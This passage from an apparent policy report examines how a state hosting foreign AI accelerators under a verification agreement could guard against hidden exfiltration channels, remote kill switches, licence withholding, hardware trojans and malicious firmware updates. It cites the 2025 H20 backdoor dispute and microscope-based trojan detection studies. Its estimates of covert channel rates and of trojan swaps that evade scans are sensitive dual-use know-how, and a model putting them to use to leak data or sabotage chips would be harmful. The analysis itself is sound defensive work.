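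An upload limit on reports protects a site much less if the site also serves customers. Suppose it answers 100 million requests a day with 500 tokens each, and the rival's agents send 1% of the requests. If a hidden function could encode one bit in each token, the agents would receive 5 × 10⁸ bits a day and could collect the 20-gigabyte copy in 320 days, about 20 times as fast as through the channel with 256 bits per chip per day. A host that already accepts this risk has little reason to refuse a short daily report for fear of losing its weights. At an isolated military site, the report might be the only regular way for data to leave, so the host should be much stricter about what it permits.

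### Signals that bypass the report

A hidden function could also communicate without using the report. The host's site draws about 150 megawatts. If the chips raised or lowered their combined power use by 1%, or 1.5 megawatts, every minute, someone with a meter on the supply might be able to read one bit a minute. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take a little over four hours, and sending the 20-gigabyte copy would take about 300,000 years. Normal changes in demand would slow the signal further. The host could smooth its power use with batteries and give the inspector only daily totals, but the inspector would again lose the detailed readings.

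Radio could be much faster, but it requires a nearby receiver. At one million bits a second, a transmitter could send the 20-gigabyte copy in less than two days. The host can shield a small test facility fairly easily, but shielding halls with 12,500 servers would be expensive. In those halls, the host could instead look for unexpected transmissions, filter the power lines that might carry them out of the building and keep the inspector's equipment away from the accelerators. Since stealing weights requires a fast channel, the host should look for strong, continuous signals first.

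Deliberate faults are harder to rule out, because some chips fail in any large cluster. Suppose the agreement allows 100 of the 100,000 chips to miss their report each day. The choice of which 100 miss it could carry about 1,100 bits, enough for four keys. If the inspector saw only the number of missing reports, and that number could be anything from 0 to 200, it could carry fewer than eight bits a day, which would still be enough to reveal a location in four days.

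The host could report failures once a month instead, and investigate any chip that failed repeatedly. It could also switch off a few healthy chips at random, so the rival could not tell a signal from noise. The inspector would have good reason to object, since a supposedly broken chip might be doing forbidden work. The inspector could ask to examine a random sample of the silent chips, as it would after a failed location check.

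The host probably can't eliminate these slow signals, so it should limit what they could reveal. A chip can't leak a location it can't determine, so the host can keep site names and addresses out of the accelerators' software. If the host changes an encryption key every hour, a rival who needs four hours to receive it will get it too late to read new traffic, although it might still decrypt anything it recorded earlier. Changing keys can't protect a chip's identity key, which is permanent.

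## Keeping remote disablement from becoming a wartime weapon

Even a host that controls every message leaving its building has to let some messages in, and a few of those could stop its chips. A leak through a narrow channel might take years to do serious harm, but a shutdown could idle the host's $3 billion cluster within a month, or within seconds if the chips accepted a direct command. A rival could delay the shutdown until the week of a war when the host most needed its models. For each disabling function, the reviewer has to find out who can trigger it, how fast it works and whether the host could keep its chips running anyway.

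### Five ways to deny a chip to its owner

People use "kill switch" for several mechanisms that need different defences.

| Method | What a rival has to do | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote command | Get a signal to the chip | Isolate the site |
| Expired licence | Refuse to issue a new one | Store licences, or share the power to issue them |
| Malicious update | Get the host to install it | Delay and test updates |
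| Throttling | Slow the chips by any of these routes | Measure their speed regularly |
| Tamper response | Set off the chip's own defences | Guard the chips and insist on a response it can reverse |

An isolated site can block a remote command, which is probably the kind of attack most people imagine. A reader commenting on Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, noted that an accelerator sits inside a server and doesn't handle its own networking, so an outside command could not reach it in a data centre that blocks remote connections. A site that serves customers is less safe, because an ordinary request could contain the trigger for a hidden function.

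Another reader described a version that would work against an isolated site, in which the chips would need a regular encrypted "stay alive" message and would stop when it failed to arrive. An expiring licence has the same effect, but more slowly. The host can block a shutdown command by cutting the cable, but that doesn't keep the licence from expiring.

A malicious update requires the host's own staff to install it, so the host has a chance to examine it first. Throttling is harder to prove. Slowing every chip in the cluster by 10% would reduce the host's computing power as much as removing 10,000 accelerators, and the supplier could blame heat or a software fault. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) mentions a similar wartime dispute, in which Ukraine's president says that curbs on SpaceX's Starshield satellite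 network are hampering the country's drone defences, while SpaceX denies throttling it. A host can prepare for such a dispute by running the same speed test every week and keeping the results.

Some chips would disable themselves when they sensed an attempt to open them. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on about one finished device in 1,000, including whether this response triggers when it should. The host also needs to know that nothing other than tampering triggers it, such as heat, vibration or a dip in the power supply. If the host had 100,000 chips and the designer had made the sensors in 1,000 of them too sensitive, a random sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

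A safeguard against backdoors can become a way to stop a chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could use a backdoor in its own processor unnoticed, but either could lock the device by making its processor produce a wrong output.

### How an offline licence works

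An offline licence gives the issuer control over a chip without a permanent connection, which an isolated military site could not accept. It works much like a prepaid electricity meter:

1. The manufacturer stores the issuer's public key in the chip, along with a counter that only the chip can change.
2. The chip produces a request containing its identity or a pseudonym, and the number of its last licence.
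3. The host reads the request and sends it to the issuer on a disc or over a one-way link.
4. The issuer checks the agreed conditions, such as a complete set of workload certificates.
5. The issuer signs a licence that names the chip, the next number in the sequence and a period of use, such as 30 days.
6. The host carries the licence in. The chip checks the signature and the number, then adds 30 days to its allowance.
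7. The chip counts down the allowance, and slows or stops when it reaches zero.

The sequence number prevents the host from loading the same licence twice. A time limit is harder to enforce, because the host supplies the chip's power and could stop or reset an ordinary clock. An inspector would probably want the chip to count hours of use instead of tracking dates. This also suits the host, since a chip doesn't use up its allowance while it is switched off.

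Renewal requests can reveal how heavily a cluster is used. If each renewal covers 30 days of running time, a cluster that renews every 30 days is running constantly, and one that renews every 60 days is idle half the time. The host could hide this by renewing on a fixed schedule, but the inspector would then have to let it accumulate unused hours.

Incoming licences could also carry hidden instructions. The host can scramble an inspector's nonce before it reaches the chip, as described earlier, but changing a licence would invalidate its signature. The host should therefore insist that each licence have a fixed format and only one possible valid signature, as it does for outgoing reports.

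### A crisis with 30-day licences

Suppose the host's 100,000 accelerators run constantly on 30-day licences from an agency of the rival state. The expiry dates are staggered, so about 3,300 chips need a new licence each day. If the agency stops issuing licences in a crisis, half the cluster will be idle after 15 days and all of it after 30.

After 15 days, half the chips would still have licences, but far fewer than half the servers could be complete. If the eight accelerators in a server expire on unrelated dates, the chance that all eight still work is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, which leaves only about 50 of the 12,500 servers complete. The host should therefore insist that all the chips in a server expire together. Even then, a training run that needed the whole cluster would be disrupted on the first day.

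A reserve prevents this. If the host had already stored six more 30-day licences for each chip, it would have another 180 days.

| Days since the agency's refusal | Share running without a reserve | Share running with a 180-day reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 50% | 100% |
| 30 | 0% | 100% |
| 180 | 0% | 100% |
| 195 | 0% | 50% |
| 210 | 0% | 0% |

The stored licences must be complete and valid without any further message from the agency. If a chip needed fresh approval to use them, the agency could refuse that too.

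If the chips count hours of use, the host could make the reserve last longer by running them in rotation. Running a fifth of the cluster at a time would keep 20,000 accelerators working for 900 days. This might be enough for hospitals, air defence and other essential services while the host looked for replacements.

The reserve also protects a host that has broken the agreement. If the inspector discovered a forbidden project and the agency stopped issuing licences the same day, the host would still have at least 180 days of full use, enough for two 90-day training runs on the whole cluster. Each day added to the reserve to protect an honest host also delays enforcement against a dishonest one by a day. An inspector might accept a 30-day reserve, which would cover a short dispute or a technical fault, but it would have little reason to accept 180 days if it wanted to be able to stop a training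 run by withholding licences.

### Shutdowns caused by hackers or faults

The licence service could also fail without the rival deciding to disable anything. If hackers took it offline for 15 days, the outage would idle half the cluster, just as the agency's refusal did. If the same service licensed the four million data-centre GPUs that Baker and colleagues valued at $120 billion, the outage would idle $60 billion worth, possibly including the inspector's own.

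If every chip renewed ten days early, none would stop in the first ten days of an outage. The inspector would lose ten days of enforcement, which it could accept more easily than losing 180.

Thieves who stole a signing key could issue licences to smugglers, so the issuer would have to cancel the key and put a new one into every chip. If it cancelled the old key before all the honest owners had installed the new one, it would shut down the chips of those who hadn't.

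Using several issuing centres makes it harder for hackers to stop all licences, but can make it easier to forge them. Suppose there are three independent centres, and hackers have a 5% chance each year of taking over any one of them. If a licence from any centre is enough, hackers can forge licences after taking over just one, which has a probability of about 14%. To stop all licences, they would have to take over all three, which has a probability of about 0.01%. If each licence needs signatures from two centres, either attack requires taking over at least two of the three, which has a probability of about 0.7%. The 5% is only an assumption, but the example shows why a host might prefer to require two signatures out of three.

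### Sharing the power to refuse

The same arithmetic applies to states that refuse on purpose. If a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* approvers, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them have to refuse before the chips stop. For example, if the approvers are the host, the inspector and three other states, 6 − *k* of them have to refuse.

| Signatures needed out of five | Who can stop the host's chips | Whose help the host needs to keep them running |
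|---|---|---|
| Five | Any one approver | All four others |
| Three | Any three acting together | Any two others |
| One | Only all five, including the host | Nobody's |

Requiring all five signatures on every licence lets any one approver use a refusal to sign as a weapon, even though the rule may seem the most careful option. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which is almost the opposite of requiring all of them to approve every licence. A host should check which of the two a draft agreement means.

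Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of a group of major states, so that disabling anyone's chips would take a consensus. If the host belonged to the group, it could license itself forever and the inspector could enforce nothing. If it did not, it would need at least one member it could rely on to license its chips. If a licence instead needed signatures from three of five states, including the host and the inspector, control would depend on which other three were chosen. Two allies of the inspector could join it in refusing to sign, leaving the host no safer than before. The host would also need protection against a firmware change that replaced the list of approvers.

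Two rival blocs could instead each be able to disable much of the other's computing. Aarne and Petrie list this as one way to preserve a balance of power. They don't expect either side to use this ability regularly, but they think it would give a state that was falling behind some leverage to ask for a slowdown or a share of the technology.

With staggered 30-day licences, neither side would gain much by refusing first. A side that retaliated a day later would have lost only about 3% more of its chips than the other at any time. But this assumes that neither side has a secret reserve or a way around the licence check. Aarne and Petrie worry about a similar case under shared chip rules, in which one state finds a flaw that lets it free its own chips while everyone else's stay restricted. In the example, the rival's industry designed both sides' chips, so the rival would be much more likely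 to have a way around the check.

### Designs that take away the weapon

Other designs limit what the rival can do even without the help of third states.

| Design | Who can stop the host's chips | What the inspector can still enforce |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own chips issue licences while the inspector watches | Only the host | Nothing directly, but it sees every licence |
| Spare approval chips in a sealed store | The issuer, until the host breaks the seal | A stop only if the host leaves the seal intact |
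| Slowdown instead of shutdown | Nobody completely, but the issuer can slow them | A lower speed |
| Exempt military chips | The issuer, but only the civilian chips | Nothing on the exempt chips |
| No disabling function | Nobody outside the host | Whatever it can achieve through sanctions or other pressure |

In the first design, the host keeps the approval chips, which sign the licences, in its own building, so the inspector can't withhold a licence. The inspector's staff watch the room, and a signed count shows how many licences the chips have issued, so the host can't issue extra ones in secret. If the host expelled the inspectors, its AI chips would keep running, but the expulsion would be a clear warning. The inspector would probably want to choose the approval chips at random from a jointly examined batch, as in the warhead proposals.

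If the host held sealed spares, the inspector could still run its own licence service in ordinary times. If that service failed, or the inspector withheld licences in a crisis, the host could break the seal and use the spares. An alarm on the store would alert the inspector immediately. The host should keep spares at several sites so that one missile or saboteur could not destroy them all, and should test some regularly in case the supplier had rigged them. The inspector might ask that each spare issue only a limited number of licences. It would then face much the same delay as with a stored reserve, but would know when the host began using the spares.

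Slowing the chips would be less dangerous to the host than stopping them, but it might achieve little for the inspector. At a tenth of their normal speed, the host's accelerators would need 900 days to complete a 90-day training run. Even at that speed, they could reach the strict treaty threshold of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days at 50% utilisation. A slowdown is therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit on the very largest projects than one as strict as 10²⁴ operations.

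It may be better to limit how many chips can work together. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could always allow any computation if it could confirm it was in a small cluster with limited network bandwidth. It could also permanently allow certain workloads an authority had once approved, such as running a model known to be safe. Under such a rule, a cluster could be split into separate servers when its licence expired. A server with eight H200s has enough memory for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, so the host could keep serving its existing models while its large training runs stopped. But the inspector could not stop the host from using a forbidden model it had already trained.

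Exempting military chips would protect the host's forces but leave its civilian economy exposed. It would also create a loophole, because 5,000 exempt accelerators at 50% utilisation could reach the strict threshold in less than five days. An inspector could therefore accept the exemption only with some other check on how the host used those chips. The host would have to make sure that the exempt chips lacked the disabling function, which is difficult if the rival designed them.

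Designing chips without a disabling function removes the licence risk, but they could still contain a hidden disabling function. Aarne and Petrie describe agreements in which the chips only supply evidence. If a state broke the rules or refused to prove that it was following them, the other states would retaliate by other means, which might include no longer complying themselves.

### The H20 dispute

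China officially raised the fear of remote shutdown in 2025, over Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export rules. Washington blocked its sale in April and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. According to *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (Tang, 2025), the regulator told the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and submit relevant materials.

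The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. It also pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. That was true, since members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, but it was evidence of what Congress might require, not of what the H20 contained.

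The first point was much weaker. Neither Tang nor Asia Times mentions any test result, code or suspect component from the regulator. Even if the unnamed experts did call the technology mature, as the regulator claimed, that would mean only that Nvidia could build it into a chip, and it might not have done so. One of Schneier's readers quoted Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who was sceptical of a deliberate backdoor and pointed to the lack of detail.

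Chinese commentators also argued mainly from what was possible. The columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted in Asia Times, wrote that Nvidia's chips have private areas of encrypted data, so adding a backdoor would be technically possible. Another commentator cited Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, on the danger of someone planting malicious code during manufacturing, packaging or testing. These are reasonable worries for a buyer who can't inspect the chip, but they apply to almost any advanced chip from abroad.

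The timing suggests trade may have played a part. American and Chinese officials had held talks in Sweden on 28 and 29 July, and on the 29th Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s, worth about $3.6 billion, from its manufacturer. Some commentators thought strong demand for the H20 could hurt sales of Huawei's Ascend chips. A security complaint could help Beijing in the talks and Huawei at home, whether or not officials believed it. The United States had banned Huawei routers in 2019 over fears of backdoors.

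### Nvidia's denial and the Clipper chip

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day, saying its chips had no backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues at greater length that the company's GPUs have no kill switches and should never have them.

The main historical comparison is with the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip offered strong encryption, but a key escrow system stored the keys so that the government could read users' messages. Researchers found basic flaws that could have allowed tampering, and the government's access reduced users' trust. Nvidia argues that a kill switch would repeat these mistakes by creating a single point of failure, which it calls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It also compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking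 brake of a car it sold.

The comparison with the Clipper chip is strongest for a licence service that one government controls, since a theft or an order could affect every chip at once. It is weaker for an agreement between states. Nvidia objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but a host that had negotiated a licence would know about it and have agreed to its terms. Unlike the Clipper chip, a licence check also doesn't have to give anyone access to data. Dividing approval among several states would reduce the risk from a single point of failure, but it would not answer Nvidia's more general point that a deliberate way to disable a chip is one more thing for hackers to attack.

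Nvidia also lists many uses of its GPUs where a shutdown could be dangerous, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. An AI agreement could exempt most of these. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement functions only on specialised AI chips and never on personal devices. But a hospital might well rely on a model running in a data centre that lost its licences.

The public evidence doesn't show that the H20 had a kill switch, but a host can't prove that Nvidia's denial is true. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to deny that the chip had one, because a confirmed kill switch would probably end its sales to any government that feared the United States. For the same reason, secretly installing one would be a large risk for the company.

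### What China bought afterwards

China's later purchases leave unclear whether its officials believed the claim. In January 2026, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Washington Examiner. The report described a government trying to balance its need for AI computing against the development of its own chip industry. Officials would probably have been slower to approve the purchases if they had been sure that Nvidia's chips contained a working kill switch, although they might have accepted the risk for commercial work.

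The opening did not last. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Nvidia told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in August that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that a company statement that month put Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres near zero. None of these reports attributes the restrictions to fear of remote shutdown, and protecting Huawei would explain them equally well.

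A state can give up a lot of computing power by refusing foreign chips. A January 2026 US rule capped shipments to China of each approved chip at half that chip's US sales. Lawfare calculates that this would still have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. China has its own chip industry to fall back on, but a smaller state that refused might have no comparable supply.

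### Foster's licensing plan

The Chip Security Act would help the government locate a diverted chip but not stop it from working, according to Infobae. Bill Foster, the Illinois congressman who co-sponsored the Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

A foreign host would need to know who would issue the licences, how long they would last and whether a chip could renew one offline. Foster's public description does not specify any of this. If an American agency were the only issuer, it could refuse licences to foreign buyers without anyone else's agreement.

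Even if the licence is checked only when a chip connects, the agency could gradually shut down a running cluster, because servers need repairs and software updates that require restarts. If the host restarted each of its 12,500 servers about once a month, on staggered dates, and the agency refused to approve any of them, half the cluster would be offline after 15 days, the same as with 30-day licences. The host could delay restarts in a crisis, but that would also delay security updates.

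### Whether enforcement has to be built in

The argument for Foster's plan is that finding a smuggled chip does not bring it back. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026). Two months earlier, Nvidia had called the known diversion insignificant. The company's new location tracking and site visits might reveal a theft sooner, but a buyer who had already installed the chips in a barred country could keep using them. An expired licence would make the chips useless to that buyer, unless the buyer could break the mechanism.

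Licences could also help an honest host. Aarne and Petrie discuss a case in which a state reports some of its chips missing and the inspector suspects it of hiding them. If the issuer could verifiably deny licences to those chips, the host could rebuild the inspector's confidence. In the example, the host could agree in advance that the issuer may refuse licences for the 2,000 chips reported missing but not for the other 98,000, so the inspector could not stop the cluster.

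Whether an agreement needs a general power to disable chips depends partly on how much a state would gain by breaking out first. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that each value winning an AI race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power and losing at nothing. If the first to break out has a 75% chance of winning, breaking out is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, compared with 1 for staying in. If the renewed race also carried an 11% chance of a catastrophe that left both sides with nothing, that value would fall to about 1. They conclude that a perceived risk of roughly 10% could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement, though they acknowledge that the model is simplistic.

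Aarne and Petrie think an agreement without built-in enforcement would probably be more stable, provided that verification works. If one side broke the agreement, the other could drop its own limits immediately. If the chips enforced the rules, the other side would first have to get around the restrictions on its own hardware, while a violator that had prepared in secret pulled ahead. The main exception would be a violation that brought a decisive advantage before anyone could respond, perhaps within hours. They do not find this particularly plausible at present.

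A 30-day licence would be too slow to prevent such a violation anyway, because half the chips would still be running after 15 days. But it could interrupt a 90-day training run if the inspector discovered the run early and the host had no large reserve. The case for giving a rival this power is therefore strongest for violations that outlast the licences but would finish before sanctions or a matching withdrawal could have any effect.

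## Checking the chip, its firmware and its updates for hidden functions

Rules about licences and report formats cover only the functions that the designer has declared, so the reviewer also has to look for undeclared ones. For example, the host's chips might stop whenever they read a certain number in a customer's request, even if the agreement requires three of five states to approve every licence.

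Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a hidden function. If the function starts only when the chip reads a particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second could need 585 years to reach it. The reviewer therefore has to examine the circuits, and then every program that can control them.

### From the circuit to the application

Baker and colleagues divide the work on each layer of a system into four steps. The supplier discloses the design, and the reviewers match it to the product, test it for weaknesses and deal with any they find. Baker and colleagues wrote mainly about the inspector's needs, but a host can follow the same steps.

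| Layer | Disclosing the design | Matching it to the product | Testing it | Dealing with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Design files, or an open-source design | Microscope scans of random chips, or supervised manufacturing | Proofs for small parts, attacks by experts, test cases | Stop relying on the chip, or cancel its keys |
| Firmware | Source code | Secure boot, plus a scan of the memory that holds the firmware | The same methods | A signed update, unless the code is permanent |
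| Hypervisor and operating system | Source code, preferably of a small system | Secure boot and a trusted compiler | The same methods, with proofs more practical for small programs | A software update |
| Application | Source code of the inspector's programs | Secure boot and a trusted compiler | The same methods | A software update |

A check on one layer depends on the layers beneath it. Firmware helps to measure the hypervisor (the program that divides a machine into separate virtual machines), so rigged firmware could load something else and still report the approved hash. It could also report a false hash of itself. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part with the first program to run at start-up. Manufacturers often make that program permanent, so the host has to certify it only once, but nobody can repair a flaw found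 later, as happened with some of Apple's chips.

Reading the source code is not enough, because a rigged compiler (the program that turns source code into a form the machine can run) can add functions that aren't in the source. To detect this, each side can compile the same source with its own tools and compare hashes of the results, if compilation gives identical results every time.

Small programs are much easier to check. In recent years, researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux, which has millions of lines of code. Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines, and a security expert told Baker and colleagues that one of these would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. Reviewers could also attempt formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says. But the proof doesn't cover anything the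 specification leaves out, such as data hidden in the timing of messages.

### Taking a chip apart

To find out what a factory built, technicians can delayer a chip, which means removing its layers one at a time by polishing or etching. They photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, and software joins the images into a map and reconstructs the circuit. The chip industry already uses these methods to investigate faults and to gather evidence for lawsuits over stolen designs.

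A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and some are harder to photograph than others. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. A factory can also change how a transistor works without changing its shape, by altering its dopants, the impurities that make silicon conduct. According to the paper, such changes are extremely difficult to find in large, advanced chips.

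Delayering destroys the chip. To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest stripping several copies to different depths and scanning them simultaneously. For a chip with 100 layers, the host would have to destroy 100 accelerators, worth $3 million at the price used earlier. The host could easily afford that for a $3 billion cluster, but it could only infer from the destroyed chips what the surviving ones contain.

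If a factory had altered 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, the host would have to scan about 300 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the designer had put the hidden function in every chip, the host could scan any one of them, but would need an honest design to compare it with.

### How well scanning finds hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. In the best public test of finding trojans by microscope, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four real chips with their design files in 2023. They could not alter finished chips, so one researcher altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Colleagues who did not know where the changes were then had to find them.

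The researchers worked with standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. In each of four designs, they made four changes that looked like added cells and six that looked like replaced ones. This gave 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The searchers photographed the lowest layer of each chip from the back, which took 23 to 53 hours per chip. They found 37 of the 40 changes, including all the added cells, and raised about 500 false alarms.

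*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the images by comparing the positions of vias, the vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots. The table gives both sets of results for the replaced cells, which are harder to detect.

| Manufacturing process | Area scanned | Cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
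|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 2.09 mm² | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nanometres | 1.85 mm² | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nanometres | 1.05 mm² | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nanometres | 0.96 mm² | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every replaced cell, although it mistook bright spots in the 65-nanometre images for vias. But the 2023 team had placed its changes at random, and a skilled attacker would swap in cells that look like the originals. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre chip that do different things but have identical via patterns. For example, a buffer, which passes on its input, can look like an inverter, which reverses it. Better microscopes of the same kind would not distinguish these pairs, though more expensive images that reveal the dopants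 might.

A few such swaps can do serious damage. On a small open-source processor, swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the check on a program's privileges always succeed. Any program could then have read protected memory, including cryptographic keys. Dorschel and colleagues designed and simulated these processors but did not manufacture them. The trojan would also become apparent as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden and succeeded. A version that waited for a secret trigger would need many more swaps.

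An H100, an AI accelerator, measures about 814 square millimetres, roughly 850 times the area scanned on the 28-nanometre chip, and its manufacturing process is several generations newer. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph just the lowest layer. Forty microscopes could do it in a month. At the same rate of false alarms per square millimetre, inspectors would have about 77,000 to examine, which would take 6,400 hours at five minutes each.

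A state could do that much work for one chip, but probably not for a sample of 300. These estimates are also optimistic, because an H100 packs its cells more tightly and would need sharper images. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, though they studied only one 28-nanometre library. Missed trojans are therefore a bigger problem for the host than false alarms.

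### Why a matching chip can still be harmful

Both studies assumed that the original design had no hidden functions and that someone had tampered with it on the way to the factory or at the factory. The host in the example can't assume the original design is clean. If the rival's company had put a hidden function in it, a perfect scan would show only that the chip matched the design.

The host would also have to check the design, starting with the code engineers write to describe what the chip should do. Design software turns this code into a list of connected components, and then into the layout that the factory receives. The host could rerun the software to check that the code produces the same layout. But Baker and colleagues point out that the software can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one design and may give different results each time. They say that matching a scanned layout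 to its design code still needs research.

The host's engineers would then have to understand what the code does. A hidden function could look like a debugging tool or a mistake. The host can reject an unexplained route to the memory without proving bad intent, because a chip passes certification only if it has no functions beyond those agreed.

### How an update can undo certification

A firmware update can change how a chip behaves even after the chip has passed every check, because secure boot accepts any firmware signed with the right key. The new version could add a hidden channel to the chip's reports or shut the chip down (see the discussion of shutdowns).

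The host should therefore treat each update as a new device to certify. It can ask for the source code, compile it and compare the result with the file it received. It can reject any encrypted part that its engineers can't read, and run the update on 1,000 accelerators before installing it on the other 99,000. A trial may reveal faults, but not a function set to activate on a date six months away, so the host still needs to read the code.

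Some proposals would make updates compulsory. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the added processor could block the accelerator unless the owner regularly installs new firmware, for instance every three months, to repair flaws and keep the rules current. But whoever signs the updates would then have the same power as a licence issuer, and the host would have only three months to certify each version. Because the interval would be adjustable, the host should insist that nobody can shorten it without its consent.

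### Who holds the signing key

The manufacturer stores a public key in the chip, and the vendor keeps the private key used to approve firmware. Baker and colleagues say the designer's usual authority to sign updates is a particular problem when one side distrusts the designer, and conclude that the parties would need a secure way to revoke the key.

Revoking a vendor's signing key works only if someone other than the vendor controls the replacement. A chip could hold several public keys and permanently cancel one by burning out a tiny fuse. If the vendor had generated all the keys, it could sign with the next one. The two states would therefore have to generate the spare keys together before the factory made the chips. They would also need to sign the existing firmware with a spare key before cancelling the old key, or the chips might not start again.

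The chip could instead require more than one signature on every update. If signatures from any two of the host, the inspector and the vendor were enough, the inspector and a vendor from the inspector's state could approve an update without the host. The host should therefore insist that no update is valid without its signature, and the inspector will want the same right.

Giving both sides a veto is less dangerous for updates than for licences, because a chip can keep running its old version without a signed update but eventually stops without a signed licence. The main drawback is that either side could block an urgent repair. This kind of shared control also needs more development. Ansari found no prototype of a similar scheme in which several parties would approve training runs, and no settled answer to what should happen when one of them does not respond.

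The host can get part of the same protection for the accelerators it already owns, without new hardware. Its staff install the updates, and the jointly held reference values described earlier would let both states decide which versions are approved. This would fail if the chip had a hidden way to load other code, and the host could rule that out only by examining the circuits.

The host could change the firmware between the inspector's checks. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that can only go up, and does so on every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. The host can easily accept this, because the counter reveals nothing if the host has kept to the agreement.

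### Freezing firmware or repairing it

The host could avoid dangerous updates by freezing the certified version, but then it could not repair flaws that researchers discovered later. If researchers found flaws in the host's firmware at the same rate as in the Intel and AMD technologies mentioned earlier, 55 a year, they would find about 14 during a 90-day review. Hackers could exploit some of them before the review finished. The inspector would also want flaws repaired, since one might let the host forge reports.

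The right choice depends on the site. An isolated military cluster can run old firmware fairly safely because an outside hacker has no easy way in. A site that serves millions of customers can't wait as long for repairs, so the two sides could agree on a faster review for those that change only a few lines. Reviewers would check the changes and everything they affect. The two sides could then do a full review and restore the earlier version if they found a problem. The chips would have to allow a return to older firmware, which many systems block so that attackers can't bring back old flaws.

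It would also help to separate the code that needs frequent fixes from the code that protects secrets. The host could freeze the start-up program and the code that handles keys, and allow quicker updates to the rest. This works only if the rest can't read the keys or send messages on its own.

### What the supplier has to reveal

So far, the inspecting side has asked for the information, but certification requires the rival's chip company to reveal its secrets to the host. A complete design would help the host's chip industry catch up. It would also show the host's intelligence service any flaws in chips that the rival uses at home, and the service might keep those flaws secret. A government that restricts exports of these chips is unlikely to approve sharing the design.

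Baker and colleagues think the loss may be smaller than it first appears. They cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the leading AI chip technology, and suggest that greater confidence in a product's security would partly compensate its maker. These points have some force, but a certification file could still reveal more than the stolen files, which may be old or incomplete, because it would have to be current, complete and explained.

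The supplier could let a few of the host's engineers read the design in a guarded room without taking copies. The engineers would have less time and fewer tools than they wanted, and they would remember some of what they read. Alternatively, a trusted cluster could compare the host's scans with the supplier's layout and release only the places where they differ. This would partly hide the layout from the host, although anyone who can scan a whole chip already has much of it. The host would also be unable to judge whether the design itself was harmless. Baker and colleagues add that such privacy technologies help only on hardware the parties already have other reasons to trust.

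### Checking a small security block

The two sides could reduce the work and the disclosure by examining only the part of the chip that holds the keys and signs the reports. If this security block took up 1% of an H100-sized chip, one microscope could photograph its lowest layer in about 13 days at the 28-nanometre speed. Twenty microscopes could do the same for the sample of 300 chips in a little over six months. Nvidia's GPUs would need a redesign first, because they use a broader-purpose processor for security instead of a dedicated block, according to Baker and colleagues.

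Checking the block would help the inspector more than the host. The inspector mainly wants to know that the reports are genuine, which depends on the block. The host also fears hidden functions in the other 99% of the chip, where the weights and customer data are. Checking the block protects the host against those functions only if every message has to pass through the block.

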